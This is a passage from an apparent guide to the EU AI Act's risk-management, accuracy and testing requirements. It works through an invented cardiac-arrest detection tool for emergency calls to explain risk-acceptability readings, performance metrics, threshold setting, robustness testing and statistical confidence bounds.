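Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that the rule looks strict but in practice lets industry set the level of acceptable risk. They would prefer providers to weigh four things openly, as courts do in negligence cases: how likely the harm is, how severe it is, what the precaution costs, and how much it reduces the system's usefulness. They suggest ALARP as a compromise because it considers cost but gives more weight to safety, and because some who apply the test require that the greater the risk, the more a precaution's cost must exceed its benefit before a provider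 can leave it out.

I think "unworkable" is too strong, because medical devices continued to reach the European market under the strict rule. The evidence shows that the rule was indeterminate and that some people evaded it. The proposed solution also leaves much to the provider's judgment, as the paper acknowledges. A commercial company would be weighing its own costs against harm to other people, which "as far as possible" was supposed to prevent.

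### What the final wording changed

Parliament proposed to fix much of this in 2023. The final Act includes some of its changes:

| | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to identify | Known and foreseeable | Reasonably foreseeable | Known and reasonably foreseeable |
| Reduction by design | "as far as possible" | "as far as technically feasible" | "in as far as technically feasible" |
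| The judgement | "judged acceptable" | "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | "judged to be acceptable" |
| Experts and stakeholders | No mention | Involved "when relevant" | No mention |
| Benefits of the system | No mention | Weighed against the measures | No mention |

The limit in Article 9(3) to risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate came from the Council, which represents the member states.

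"Technically feasible" partly answers the first premise. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred it to "as far as possible" because the Commission had no record of interpreting "technically feasible" literally. But they thought it also needed to be softened by the other references to reasonableness in Parliament's draft, and the legislature dropped the most important of those. Read literally, the phrase excludes only what engineers cannot do, so another month of training is feasible even if it costs a million euros. In the Edwards judgment, "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible", and "technically feasible" seems closer to the latter.

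So the final Act does not say where to stop. Article 9(3) uses the word "reasonably", but to decide which risks count, and it would be a stretch to read it as a limit on how far to reduce them. The adjective "appropriate" in Article 9(2) leaves room for proportionality without requiring any particular version of it. The word that has to do most of the work is "acceptable", and the Act leaves the provider to make that judgement first. (Whether a company ought to have this power is a separate dispute.)

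### How lawyers now read Article 9

Fraser and Bello y Villarino credit Schuett's *Risk Management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), which was also based on the drafts, with explaining how the paragraphs of Article 9 fit together. Schuett reads the Article as a backup, because a system can meet all the other requirements and still be dangerous. The provider must therefore look for the remaining risks, at least once during development and once before release, and repeat the process until every risk is acceptable. If it cannot achieve this, it must abandon the system. A risk is generally acceptable if the benefits clearly outweigh it, but the provider's own appetite for risk is not decisive, because the Act exists to protect other people.

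*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) interprets Article 9(5) of the final text as an ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") requirement. On this reading, a provider must keep reducing risk until the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to what it achieves. This is a sensible policy, but the text offers limited support for it, since neither "grossly disproportionate" nor "reasonably practicable" appears in Article 9. Teichmann also treats "as far as possible", which remains in Article 15(4), as equivalent to ALARP, an equivalence the Commission rejected for medical devices.

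Teichmann's more useful point is that the acceptable level of risk falls as techniques improve, because Article 8(1) requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art. If nobody knows how to detect cardiac arrests in calls with heavy background noise, the company can argue that it has done what it could. Once competitors have solved the problem, that argument fails, even if the company's tool is no worse than before.

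*AI Risk Management – A Law and Economics Perspective* (Goehsl, 2026) discusses a third approach, which comes from economics. Under this approach, the provider must add a measure whenever the value of the harm it prevents exceeds its cost, including any loss of usefulness. Unlike ALARP, this gives no extra weight to safety. One can then add a check on the whole system, under which a medical device may carry more remaining risk than software for a pleasure boat. Some harms, such as a wrongful refusal of asylum, have no agreed price, so part of the comparison has to be made in words.

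People who know that a patient died tend to overestimate how predictable the death was, so an official might reject a judgement that was reasonable at the time. One remedy borrows the business judgment rule from company law, under which courts ask whether managers decided in good faith and with enough information. I would be wary of borrowing too much, because that rule protects managers who risk their own company's money, while a provider under Article 9 risks other people's lives. Still, providers have good reason to write down the evidence and the argument for accepting a risk before release.

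### What the draft standard leaves open

The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, does not settle which of these readings is correct. According to the scope in the text that CEN sent to its members, the standard requires providers to establish objective criteria for accepting risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two companies could therefore follow the same procedure and accept different levels of risk. A presumption of conformity could hardly cover those levels, because the standard does not set them.

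DIN's contents list shows that the draft includes a clause on a policy for establishing the criteria, under the responsibilities of management. Separate clauses cover the criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk, and the evaluations against those criteria are also separate. One annex discusses the objective evidence behind the criteria, and another covers fundamental rights. The draft defines objective evidence as data that support the existence or truth of something, so a director's feeling that 150 misses is acceptable would not qualify.

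The introduction also tells providers to take account of the state of the art when they decide whether a system is fit for the market. A note to the definition equates this with currently and generally accepted good practice in technology, which need not include the latest experimental research. This settles one of the questions that Fraser and Bello y Villarino raised in the way they feared, because the state of the art is then what the industry does now, which need not be the best that anybody could do. However, the introduction does not say that matching current practice is enough.

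### Fewer misses, more false alarms

A choice the company faces makes the differences between the readings clearer. It could lower the score at which the tool raises a flag. This would cut missed arrests from 150 to 120 a year but double false flags from 2,970 to 5,940, adding 99 false flags for each additional arrest caught.

To compare the two settings, it needs to know what happens after misses and false flags. Suppose, for illustration, that dispatchers would have recognised 20 of the 30 additional arrests unaided, and that one in ten of the other 10 patients survives because of the flag. The new setting then saves one life a year. Suppose also that dispatchers send an ambulance needlessly after one false flag in ten, which makes 297 extra trips a year, and that one trip in 1,000 fatally delays help for somebody else. These delays cause about 0.3 deaths a year, so the net gain is about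 0.7 lives. If each trip costs €500, the ambulance service pays €148,500 a year, or about €211,000 for each net life saved.

| Reading | What the company must ask | Must it change the setting? |
|---|---|---|
| As far as possible, ignoring cost | Would fewer people die overall? | Yes |
| ALARP | Is the cost grossly disproportionate to the lives saved? | Yes, almost certainly |
| Economic reading | Is a life worth more than €211,000? | Yes, on any usual valuation |
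| No worse than current practice | Do comparable systems do better? | Only if they do |
| Benefit outweighs risk | Does the tool do more good than harm as it is? | No |

"As far as possible" gives a sensible answer only if the company applies it to the overall risk. If the company minimised only missed arrests, it would lower the score at which the tool flags a call to zero. The tool would then flag all 100,000 calls, and dispatchers would learn nothing from a flag. Minimising only false flags would mean switching the tool off. Even when minimising the overall risk, the company could not necessarily stop at 120 missed arrests. It would have to try 110 and then 100, and look for a better model that catches more arrests without the extra false flags.

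The ALARP calculation includes the deaths caused by needless trips. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* advises companies to offset the risk a measure transfers to other people against its benefit, to the extent that they control that risk. Counting the money is slightly awkward, because Edwards concerned the owner's own sacrifice and here the ambulance service pays. But €211,000 is a low cost for saving a life, so the company would struggle to call it grossly disproportionate, whoever pays.

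The numerical bands are of limited help because the result depends on who is counted. On the same assumptions, the 150 misses lead to five deaths a year. If the dispatch centre serves a million people, the yearly risk per resident is 1 in 200,000, well inside the middle region. But for a person whose heart has just stopped, the risk is 1 in 200. The bands assume a risk spread over a year of ordinary life, and the company could make its tool look safer by counting more people who never call.

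Under the other two readings, the company can keep its current setting. If similar tools also miss about 150 arrests, the tool is no worse than current practice. If it saves far more people than it harms, its benefit outweighs its risk at either setting. Both readings work better as a minimum standard for the whole product than as a way to choose between two versions of it.

Under the final Act, I think the company probably has to make the change if these figures hold. Changing one number in the software is clearly feasible and reduces the overall risk, and nothing in Article 9 expressly lets the company refuse because of the cost. A provider that wants to rely on cost should at least be able to show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, since this would satisfy ALARP as well as the more lenient readings.

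The answer depends more on the invented figures than on which reading of "acceptable" the company chooses. If one needless trip in 297 led to a death, rather than the assumed one in 1,000, the new setting would save no lives overall. The same could happen if dispatchers lost patience with the tool, because only about one flag in eight would be a real arrest, compared with more than one in five now. Before debating what "acceptable" means, the company should ask the ambulance service what happens after a false flag.

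The 80% objective needs separate justification. On the assumptions above, the 50 extra misses it allows would lead to one or two more deaths each year. Since the tool can already do better, "as far as possible" and ALARP would both make it hard to accept 200 misses as the normal level. The company could still keep 80% as the failure threshold, provided its criteria also require it to use the tool's safest available setting.

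## Choosing a measure of performance

The emergency-call company set an objective of flagging 80% of cardiac arrests, but it could have chosen a different measure. On the same 100,000 calls, the same tool scores 96.9%, 85% or 22.3%, depending on which calls are counted. The AI Act lets the provider choose the measure, but the provider must declare the result to its customers and explain why the measure suits the system.

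### What the provider must declare and justify

Article 15(1) requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In machine learning, "accuracy" is the share of correct answers, but the Act uses the word more loosely. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Commission's request to the standards bodies defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform its task, and distinguishes this from statistical accuracy. The appropriate level depends on the intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, according to the European Commission's *Recital 74* page.

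The European Commission's *Article 15* page also covers the other two qualities, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness means the system is "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that come from the people and systems around it. Cybersecurity means it withstands outsiders' attempts to change its use, outputs or performance.

The ambulance service sees the figures in the instructions for use. Article 15(3) requires the instructions to declare the tool's levels of accuracy and the metrics used. Article 13(3)(b) adds robustness and cybersecurity, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected level of any of the three (European Commission, *Article 13*). If the company knows that its tool does worse on calls from moving cars, the instructions must include that. Recital 74 also urges providers to avoid misleading statements.

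Authorities can demand a system's technical documentation. *Annex IV* requires this documentation to include the metrics used, the main characteristics of the test data, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. It must also give the expected accuracy overall and for specific groups of people, and explain what the system was designed to optimise and which trade-offs the provider made.

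Point 4 of the annex then requires "a description of the appropriateness of the performance metrics for the specific AI system", but gives no further guidance. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that neither the Act nor existing standards prescribe a metric for a given use or a form for the justification. They recommend that providers record the value judgements behind a metric as well as the statistics. For the emergency-call tool, this means that the provider should consider what happens to a patient after each kind of error before choosing a metric.

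### What the accuracy standard covers so far

The planned European standard on accuracy has no public draft. In its December 2025 *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) expected a joint draft on accuracy and robustness to go out for comment on 11 February 2026. Accuracy then became a separate project in August. A shortage of experts may have contributed to the delay. In an undated notice, *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, StandICT.eu appealed "urgently" for people who knew either subject.

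According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the joint standard was meant to set out how to select, measure and validate accuracy metrics, and what to document. The separate standard will probably address similar topics. They expect harmonised standards on accuracy to focus on procedure and leave the hard choices to providers, partly because there is no general scientific consensus on acceptable error rates across fields.

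More specific standards may help sooner. In July 2026, Portail Qualité listed three that were still in development:

| Standard | Systems covered |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 4213 | Classification, regression, clustering and recommendation |
| ISO/IEC 23282 | Natural language processing |
| prEN 18281 | Computer vision |

The emergency-call tool sorts calls into two classes, so ISO/IEC 4213 is the closest match. According to ETUC, the language and vision standards will define evaluation methods and give guidance on selecting, applying and interpreting them.

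### Four outcomes and five measures

Every call ends in one of four ways, which have standard names:

| | Flag | No flag |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest | 850 true positives (TP) | 150 false negatives (FN) |
| Any other call | 2,970 false positives (FP) | 96,030 true negatives (TN) |

The usual metrics divide one part of this table by another:

| Metric | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all calls | 96,880 / 100,000 = 96.9% |
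| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 850 / 1,000 = 85% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 96,030 / 99,000 = 97% |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 850 / 3,820 = 22.3% |
| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | 96,030 / 96,180 = 99.8% |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are right. (Machine-learning papers usually call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision".)

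Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, which explains why a tool that never raises a flag can beat the real one. If *p* is the share of calls that concern a cardiac arrest, then:

> accuracy = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × specificity

Here *p* is 1%, so sensitivity carries one hundredth of the weight in accuracy. If the company improved its tool until it caught every arrest, accuracy would rise from 96.88% to 97.03%. Switching the tool off would remove all the false flags and raise accuracy to 99%. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the real example of a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a system that always answered "no melanoma" could score about the same.

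Sensitivity avoids this problem but can also mislead, because a tool that flags every call reaches 100%. Specificity can mislead too, because a tool that flags no calls reaches 100%. A provider therefore has to report both, from the same test at the same setting.

Dispatchers will notice the positive predictive value most, because they see the flags and not the 96,030 calls that the tool rightly ignored. More than three flags in four are wrong, although the tool is right about 97% of ordinary calls. There are just so many ordinary calls. The formula shows how much depends on *p*:

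> positive predictive value = (*p* × sensitivity) / (*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity))

At a dispatch centre with 500 arrests in 100,000 calls, the same tool would raise 425 correct flags and 2,985 false ones, so its positive predictive value would fall to 12.5%. The company therefore cannot promise every customer a positive predictive value of 22.3%, but it can report sensitivity and specificity, which carry over better between centres as long as the calls are similar. It can also show what positive predictive value these imply for centres with more or fewer arrests.

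Some metrics combine several others in one number. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, is 35.3% for this tool. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 91%. A reader cannot tell from either figure how many patients the tool missed. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue for reporting the components separately, because an outsider can hardly work out the priorities built into a combined score. A combined score helps engineers rank many candidate models, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether to release one.

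These metrics also don't measure how quickly the system raises a flag. A flag four minutes into a call counts as a true positive even if the patient needed chest compressions three minutes earlier. The company should count a flag as a success only if it comes within the time limit in its requirements, and declare that limit next to the sensitivity figure.

### Whether the score means what it seems to mean

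Version 2.3 of the tool flags calls that score 0.6 or above. A dispatcher who saw "0.6" on the screen would probably take it to mean a 60% chance of cardiac arrest. Statisticians call a score calibrated if it works this way, so that about 60% of the calls that score about 0.6 turn out to be arrests.

This tool's score is not calibrated. If it were, at least 60% of flagged calls would be arrests, but only 22.3% are. The gap is wider just below the threshold. The lower setting the company considered earlier would flag 3,000 more calls, of which 30 are arrests, so a score just under 0.6 corresponds to about a 1% chance of an arrest.

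To check calibration, the company can group calls by score and compare each group's average score with its share of arrests. It can then correct the scores by replacing each one with the chance of an arrest it corresponds to, using different calls from those in the final test. If the order of the scores stays the same and the threshold moves with them, the tool flags the same calls as before, so its sensitivity and specificity do not change.

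A well-calibrated tool can still be useless. At this dispatch centre, where 1% of calls are cardiac arrests, a tool that gave every call a score of 1% would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not distinguish cardiac arrests from other calls. Calibration matters when people see the score or when the provider uses it to set the threshold.

### Where to set the threshold

The operating point is the score above which the tool raises a flag. Moving it trades missed arrests against false alarms, so the right place depends on how bad each error is. Let *M* be the harm from a miss, *F* the harm from a false alarm, and *p* now the chance that one particular call concerns a cardiac arrest. Leaving the call unflagged does an expected harm of *p* × *M*. Flagging it does an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *F*. The tool should flag the call when the harm from silence is greater:

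> *p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*M* + *F*)

Under the assumptions used earlier to compare the two settings, 30 missed arrests lead to one death, and so do 10,000 false flags. *M* is therefore 1/30 of a death and *F* is 1/10,000. A miss is about 333 times as bad as a false alarm, so the tool should flag any call with more than a 0.3% chance of being an arrest. Calls just under the present threshold have about a 1% chance, so the threshold is too high.

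The company can reach the same result by counting, without calibrating anything. Moving from 150 misses to 120 adds 99 false flags for each extra arrest caught, well below 333. If moving on to 110 misses would add another 4,000 false flags, or 400 for each extra arrest caught, the company should stop at 120.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues object to this kind of calculation because a single factor for the relative importance of two errors assumes that people can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service, an assumption some ethicists reject. The objection is weaker here, where both errors cause deaths, than in exam scoring, where there is no agreed unit for comparing a wrongly failed pupil with a wrongly passed one.

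But every operating point implies a ratio between the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm, even if the provider never states it. If the company keeps its present threshold when it could catch 30 more arrests at 99 false flags each, it is treating a miss as no worse than 99 false alarms. It may as well write the ratio down, and it can do so where Annex IV requires it to describe trade-offs.

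A weakness that matters more in practice is that the formula treats every flag as independent. The three-thousandth false alarm of the year counts the same as the first, although dispatchers may have lost patience with the tool by then. The company therefore needs to measure how dispatchers behave at each setting before it relies on the ratio.

Once it has chosen, the instructions for use could include a statement like this, based on the present setting:

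> For calls in Dutch, the tool at its standard setting flags 85% of cardiac arrests and 3% of other calls. If one call in 100 concerns a cardiac arrest, about 22% of flags are correct.

If customers can change the setting themselves, the manual needs a row of figures for each one they can select.

### Noise, unfamiliar calls and attacks

Robustness metrics compare performance under difficult conditions with performance under normal ones. To test the effect of noise, the company could add traffic sounds or a barking dog to recorded calls at several volumes and run the tool again. If sensitivity falls from 85% to 78%, the company should report both numbers, because the size of the fall alone could mislead. A tool that drops from 70% to 69% is steadier but misses more patients. The company also has to repeat the test on calls that should not be flagged, since noise can create false flags too.

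Unfamiliar inputs are calls unlike those the tool was trained on, such as a call about a drowned child or from someone speaking through an interpreter. The company can measure the tool's sensitivity on each unfamiliar type of call and how often it reports that it cannot assess one. A message such as "no assessment" keeps the dispatcher alert, whereas a dispatcher who sees no message cannot distinguish this from an all-clear.

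*Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of a tool that ranks waiting patients by risk. The researchers tested it at two dispatch centres between 2021 and 2024, and compared its C-index on old records kept out of training with its C-index on trial patients. The C-index is the chance that the model ranks a patient who had a given outcome above one who did not. They found no systematic fall, but the values ranged from 0.583 to 0.746, where guessing would score 0.5, so performance was steady but modest. They also updated the model twice during the trial, so the comparison does not show how an unchanged model would have performed over time.

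Deliberate attacks need a separate test, because a noise test measures average performance and an attacker looks for the worst case. The company would define what an attacker can do, such as adding a sound too faint for a dispatcher to notice. It would then measure the share of arrests that the attacker can hide and the share of ordinary calls that the attacker can turn into flags. A hoaxer who wanted to tie up ambulances would prefer to cause false flags. The result holds only for the attacks tested, and a more sophisticated attack may succeed later.

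Machine-learning researchers often call resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail "adversarial robustness", whereas Article 15 lists such attacks under cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) aims to connect the legal terms with the technical ones. If a provider files a test under the wrong heading, an authority might look for it elsewhere. ETUC reported in December 2025 that ISO/IEC 24029-3, an international draft on statistical methods for measuring the robustness of neural networks, was open for voting.

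### A better score without a better outcome

A tool can do well on all of these metrics without helping anyone. The clearest evidence comes from Copenhagen, where researchers tested a real tool much like the invented one. The work is several years old, and speech recognition has improved a great deal since. According to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, the tool transcribed calls and passed the text to a classifier, which gave no reasons for its predictions.

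The first study, *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (Blomberg, Folke and colleagues, 2019), retrospectively compared the model with dispatchers using recordings of 108,607 emergency calls. The model recognised more of the cardiac arrests and took a median of 44 seconds to do so, compared with 54 for the dispatchers.

A randomised trial followed. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, let the model listen to live calls from September 2018 to December 2019. On live calls it did about as well as on the recordings:

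| | Dispatchers, recordings | Model, recordings | Dispatchers, live | Model, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 72.5% | 84.1% | 77.5% | 85.0% |
| Specificity | 98.8% | 97.3% | 99.6% | 97.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 33.0% | 20.9% | 55.8% | 17.8% |

(By plain accuracy the dispatchers would have won on live calls, with about 99.5% against 97.3%.)

In 5,242 calls where the model suspected a cardiac arrest, a computer decided at random whether the dispatcher would see the alert. The researchers analysed the 654 of these calls that concerned a confirmed cardiac arrest and met their other criteria. Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%), compared with 304 of 336 (90.5%) for those who did not see it. A difference of this size could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.15). The alert did not make recognition faster either, and dispatchers gave instructions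 for chest compressions about equally often in both groups.

The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the alerts. The researchers planned it to detect a difference of ten percentage points, but it included only cardiac arrests that the model had caught, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without help. Even if dispatchers had followed every alert, recognition could have risen by at most 9.5 points. A rise of two or three points would still be worth having for these patients, but detecting it would have needed a much larger trial.

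Still, most of the model's advantage over the dispatchers disappeared when they had to act on its alerts. In the group that saw alerts, dispatchers failed to recognise 22 arrests despite the warning on the screen. Blomberg and colleagues blame low compliance. They say they should have trained the dispatchers more and recommend better specificity so that alerts become more relevant. The positive predictive value makes the dispatchers' behaviour easy to understand, since more than four in five alerts were false. Heeding every alert in both groups would have caught 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on a full cardiac arrest response, or about 28 for each additional arrest.

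The trial also shows how a metric can leave out a failure. An undersized server kept crashing or falling behind, so the model processed only 74.7% of the calls, and the 85.0% sensitivity covers only those. The researchers found that the downtime affected arrests and other calls equally, so the model would have caught only about 64% of all arrests, fewer than the dispatchers did. A provider under Article 15 should count calls that the tool never processed as misses, or declare its availability separately. Article 15(4) suggests backup systems for such problems.

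Few trials have followed. In *Use of artificial intelligence in the out-of-hospital care settings*, Miles, Brady and colleagues (2026) reviewed 236 publications from 2013 to 2024. Fewer than 15% reported a working deployment, and fewer than 5% described sustained use with an evaluation. The only randomised trial they mention on recognising cardiac arrest is the Copenhagen one.

The Swedish trial had a somewhat better result on a different task, choosing which waiting low-priority patient should get an ambulance that had become free. Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the sickest patient in 68.3% of cases with the tool, against 62.5% without it. Spangler and colleagues describe the finding as at the edge of statistical significance. They stopped the trial early, with 1,245 cases instead of the planned 1,500, and warn that a different random seed for filling in missing data could put the result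 on either side of the significance threshold.

Dispatchers in Sweden chose the tool's top-ranked patient 80.9% of the time when they could see its ranking, compared with 54.0% in the control group. So people sometimes follow such tools, perhaps more readily when the tool helps with a choice they already have to make than when it interrupts them. The screen also showed whether the model was confident. Its confident rankings were right more often, but dispatchers followed them hardly more often than the others.

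For the emergency-call company, the share of cardiac arrests that the dispatcher recognises with the tool running is a better measure of benefit than the share the tool flags (its sensitivity). It is harder to obtain because it requires a trial or at least simulated calls. The company needs both figures because, if recognition fails to improve, it can use the tool's sensitivity to tell whether the fault lies in the software or in how people use it.

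### When the output is text

Suppose the company adds a language model that summarizes each call for the ambulance crew. The summaries cannot be sorted into the four cells of a confusion matrix, because two good summaries may have hardly a sentence in common, and a single wrong word can make a summary bad.

One solution is to check the open-ended output with small questions that have definite answers. Clinicians could list what each summary must contain, such as the address, whether the patient is breathing and any danger at the scene, and what it must not contain, such as a drug allergy that nobody mentioned. Each item is then right or wrong, and the company can count omissions and inventions separately. It should not just average the items, because a summary with nine correct details and the wrong address would score 90% even though the crew would go to the wrong street.

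Checking thousands of summaries by hand is slow, so developers often have a second language model grade them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023), an early test of this approach, found that a strong model agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. It also found that such graders could favour longer answers or whichever answer came first.

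An automated grader is itself a classifier, so the company can test it in the same way as the emergency-call tool. In a hypothetical test, experts read 1,000 summaries and find that 100 contain an error that could mislead the crew. The grader passes 882 of the 900 good summaries and 40 of the 100 bad ones. It agrees with the experts on 94.2% of the summaries but passes 40% of those with dangerous errors. Agreement is the same measure as accuracy and has the same weakness. The company should therefore measure the grader's sensitivity to dangerous errors, and measure it again whenever either model changes.

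Many providers will build on a general-purpose model that comes with published benchmark scores. Whether those scores belong in the file depends on the benchmark's validity, meaning whether the score reflects the ability it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates when comparing models. Many claimed to measure something broad, such as reasoning, without defining it clearly.

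Scoring errors can be cruder than that. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examines tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. In one customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, because some tasks were impossible and the scoring accepted an empty response. Running a do-nothing system through every test takes very little effort, and a provider should include its score in the file.

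Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. In April 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues wrote that it was uncertain whether anyone was developing them. They also note that most machine learning evaluation compares models with one another, while the Act's accuracy requirement concerns how well a particular system serves a particular purpose. A model that leads every ranking can therefore still summarise emergency calls badly.

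Even a valid test of the model may not predict what happens when people use it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. The language models, which are now old, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on their own. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked. Participants left out details the models needed and did not always pick out the right suggestion from the reply. The equivalent test for the call summaries would give them to ambulance crews and check whether the crews arrive at the right door with the right equipment.

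## Setting an acceptance limit and testing against it

The emergency-call tool flags 85% of cardiac arrests, and the company's objective is at least 80%. Before release, the company has to show by testing that the tool meets this objective. The test needs an acceptance limit, a set of calls and a rule for deciding when a passing result is unlikely to be due to chance. The AI Act does not specify a sample size or confidence level.

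### What "probabilistic thresholds" means

Under Article 9(6), in the text on the European Commission's page, testing helps the provider find the best measures against the system's risks, and it must ensure that the system performs consistently and meets the other requirements for high-risk systems. Under Article 9(8), the provider must test before release at the latest, "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The Commission's 2021 proposal used "preliminarily defined", which could have meant that the metrics and thresholds were provisional, and the change to "prior" removes that ambiguity.

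The Act does not define "probabilistic threshold". The term could mean a limit on a probability, such as a 20% limit on the chance that the tool misses an arrest. It could mean a limit that the test must show the tool meets with a stated confidence, such as 95%. It could also mean the cut-off on the system's own score, which is 0.6 for version 2.3. The cut-off is the least likely meaning, because it is a setting of the tool being tested and can hardly be the standard the tool is tested against.

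Technical writers mostly combine the other two meanings. In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, a position paper on the draft Act, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) call for minimum values based on the risks and enough random samples to establish with statistical confidence that the system meets them. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose setting a maximum failure probability and testing, at a chosen confidence level, that the system does not exceed it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask how much of the range of plausible results should lie above the limit, but leave the question open.

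None of this binds an authority. A company that measured 81% on 100 arrests could argue from the text alone that it had met an 80% threshold. But Article 9(6) requires testing to "ensure" performance, and a result that could easily be due to luck does little to ensure it. A careful provider would record the limit, the confidence level and the cut-off, which covers all three meanings.

The draft quality management standard from CEN-CENELEC requires limits for validation as well as for verification, so the company also needs a limit for the session in which dispatchers work through simulated calls. The company might require dispatchers to notice at least 95% of flags within ten seconds.

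### Where the number comes from

The most defensible source for an acceptance limit is the company's own risk acceptability criterion. Suppose the criterion allows at most seven preventable deaths from missed arrests for every 1,000 arrests. Under the earlier assumptions, 30 misses lead to one death, so the tool may miss at most 210 of the 1,000 arrests. It must therefore flag at least 79%, which the company rounds up to 80%. Nessler and colleagues want every limit to come from the risk analysis. They write that the likelihood of a failure is usually a given in conventional engineering, whereas the developer of a trained model has to choose a target for it.

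The limit has a weakness, because it depends on every guess used to calculate it. For example, the calculation assumes that dispatchers recognise two-thirds of the missed arrests unaided. If they recognise only half, every 20 misses lead to one death. The tool may then miss only 140 arrests, which raises the limit to 86%, and the same tool would fail.

A limit based on current human practice is easier to explain to an official. In the Copenhagen trial, dispatchers recognised 77.5% of cardiac arrests on live calls, so 80% looks like an improvement. But the same research group had found 72.5% on older recordings, and a provider could choose whichever figure suited it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether the comparison should be with an average person or the best one, and point out that the answer depends on the system's role. Software that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should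 do better than the dermatologist, while software that only supplements a family doctor's judgement may not need to perform as well. A new kind of use may have no human practice to compare with.

Comparable systems give a more direct benchmark. The Copenhagen model flagged 85.0% of arrests on the live calls it processed, which makes 80% look modest. However, another product may work in another language, count arrests differently or accept more false flags in return for fewer misses. A limit defined only as "better than the previous version" is also weak, because the previous version may have been bad. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a classification of gaps in compliance with the Act, treats such relative descriptions as a gap, along with limits that cover only the model and not the whole system.

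The provider can also base the limit on what is technically achievable. This fits the duty to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, but the best achievable result may not be safe enough. The approach is also easy to abuse, because a company whose system scores 85% in development can set the limit at 80% and call that the state of the art.

*Governance-as-Code* (2026) combines a claimed result with an outside benchmark in a formula for robustness:

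> limit = the higher of (floor) and (claimed level − tolerated drop)

The floor comes from the state of the art, such as a published benchmark or a harmonised standard. If the company claims 82% sensitivity in heavy traffic noise and tolerates a drop of four points, the limit is 78%, which is above a floor of 75%. A provider that claims lower sensitivity gets an easier limit, so the protection depends on the floor. Without a standard for emergency calls, the company would have to propose a floor itself. In a white paper on European AI standards, Galisai (2026) argues that sector-specific documents should set thresholds and acceptance criteria, while the general standards cover process and evidence.

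Until such documents exist, the company would do best to derive the limit from its risk criterion and use the other sources as checks. If dispatchers working alone, a rival product or the company's own prototype does clearly better than 80%, the company has to explain why 80% is enough.

### Why 85 out of 100 fails

Suppose the limit is 80% sensitivity with 95% confidence, and the tool flags 85 of 100 arrests. A tool with a true sensitivity of exactly 80% would flag at least 85 about 13% of the time, so the result could plausibly be due to chance. At 95% confidence, the test may pass a tool that falls short of the limit at most 5% of the time, so 85 is not enough to pass.

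To apply this rule, the company calculates a lower confidence bound, *L*, which is roughly the lowest true sensitivity that is still plausible given the result. For *k* hits in *n* arrests, the exact method, named after Clopper and Pearson, finds the *L* at which *k* or more hits would have a 5% chance:

> Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *L*ⁱ × (1 − *L*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, adding up the terms from *i* = *k* to *i* = *n*

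C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* arrests out of *n*. The spreadsheet function BETA.INV(0.05, *k*, *n* − *k* + 1) solves the equation. For 85 hits in 100, the bound is 77.8%, so the tool fails. At the same 85% hit rate, 340 hits in 400 give a bound of 81.7%, so the tool passes.

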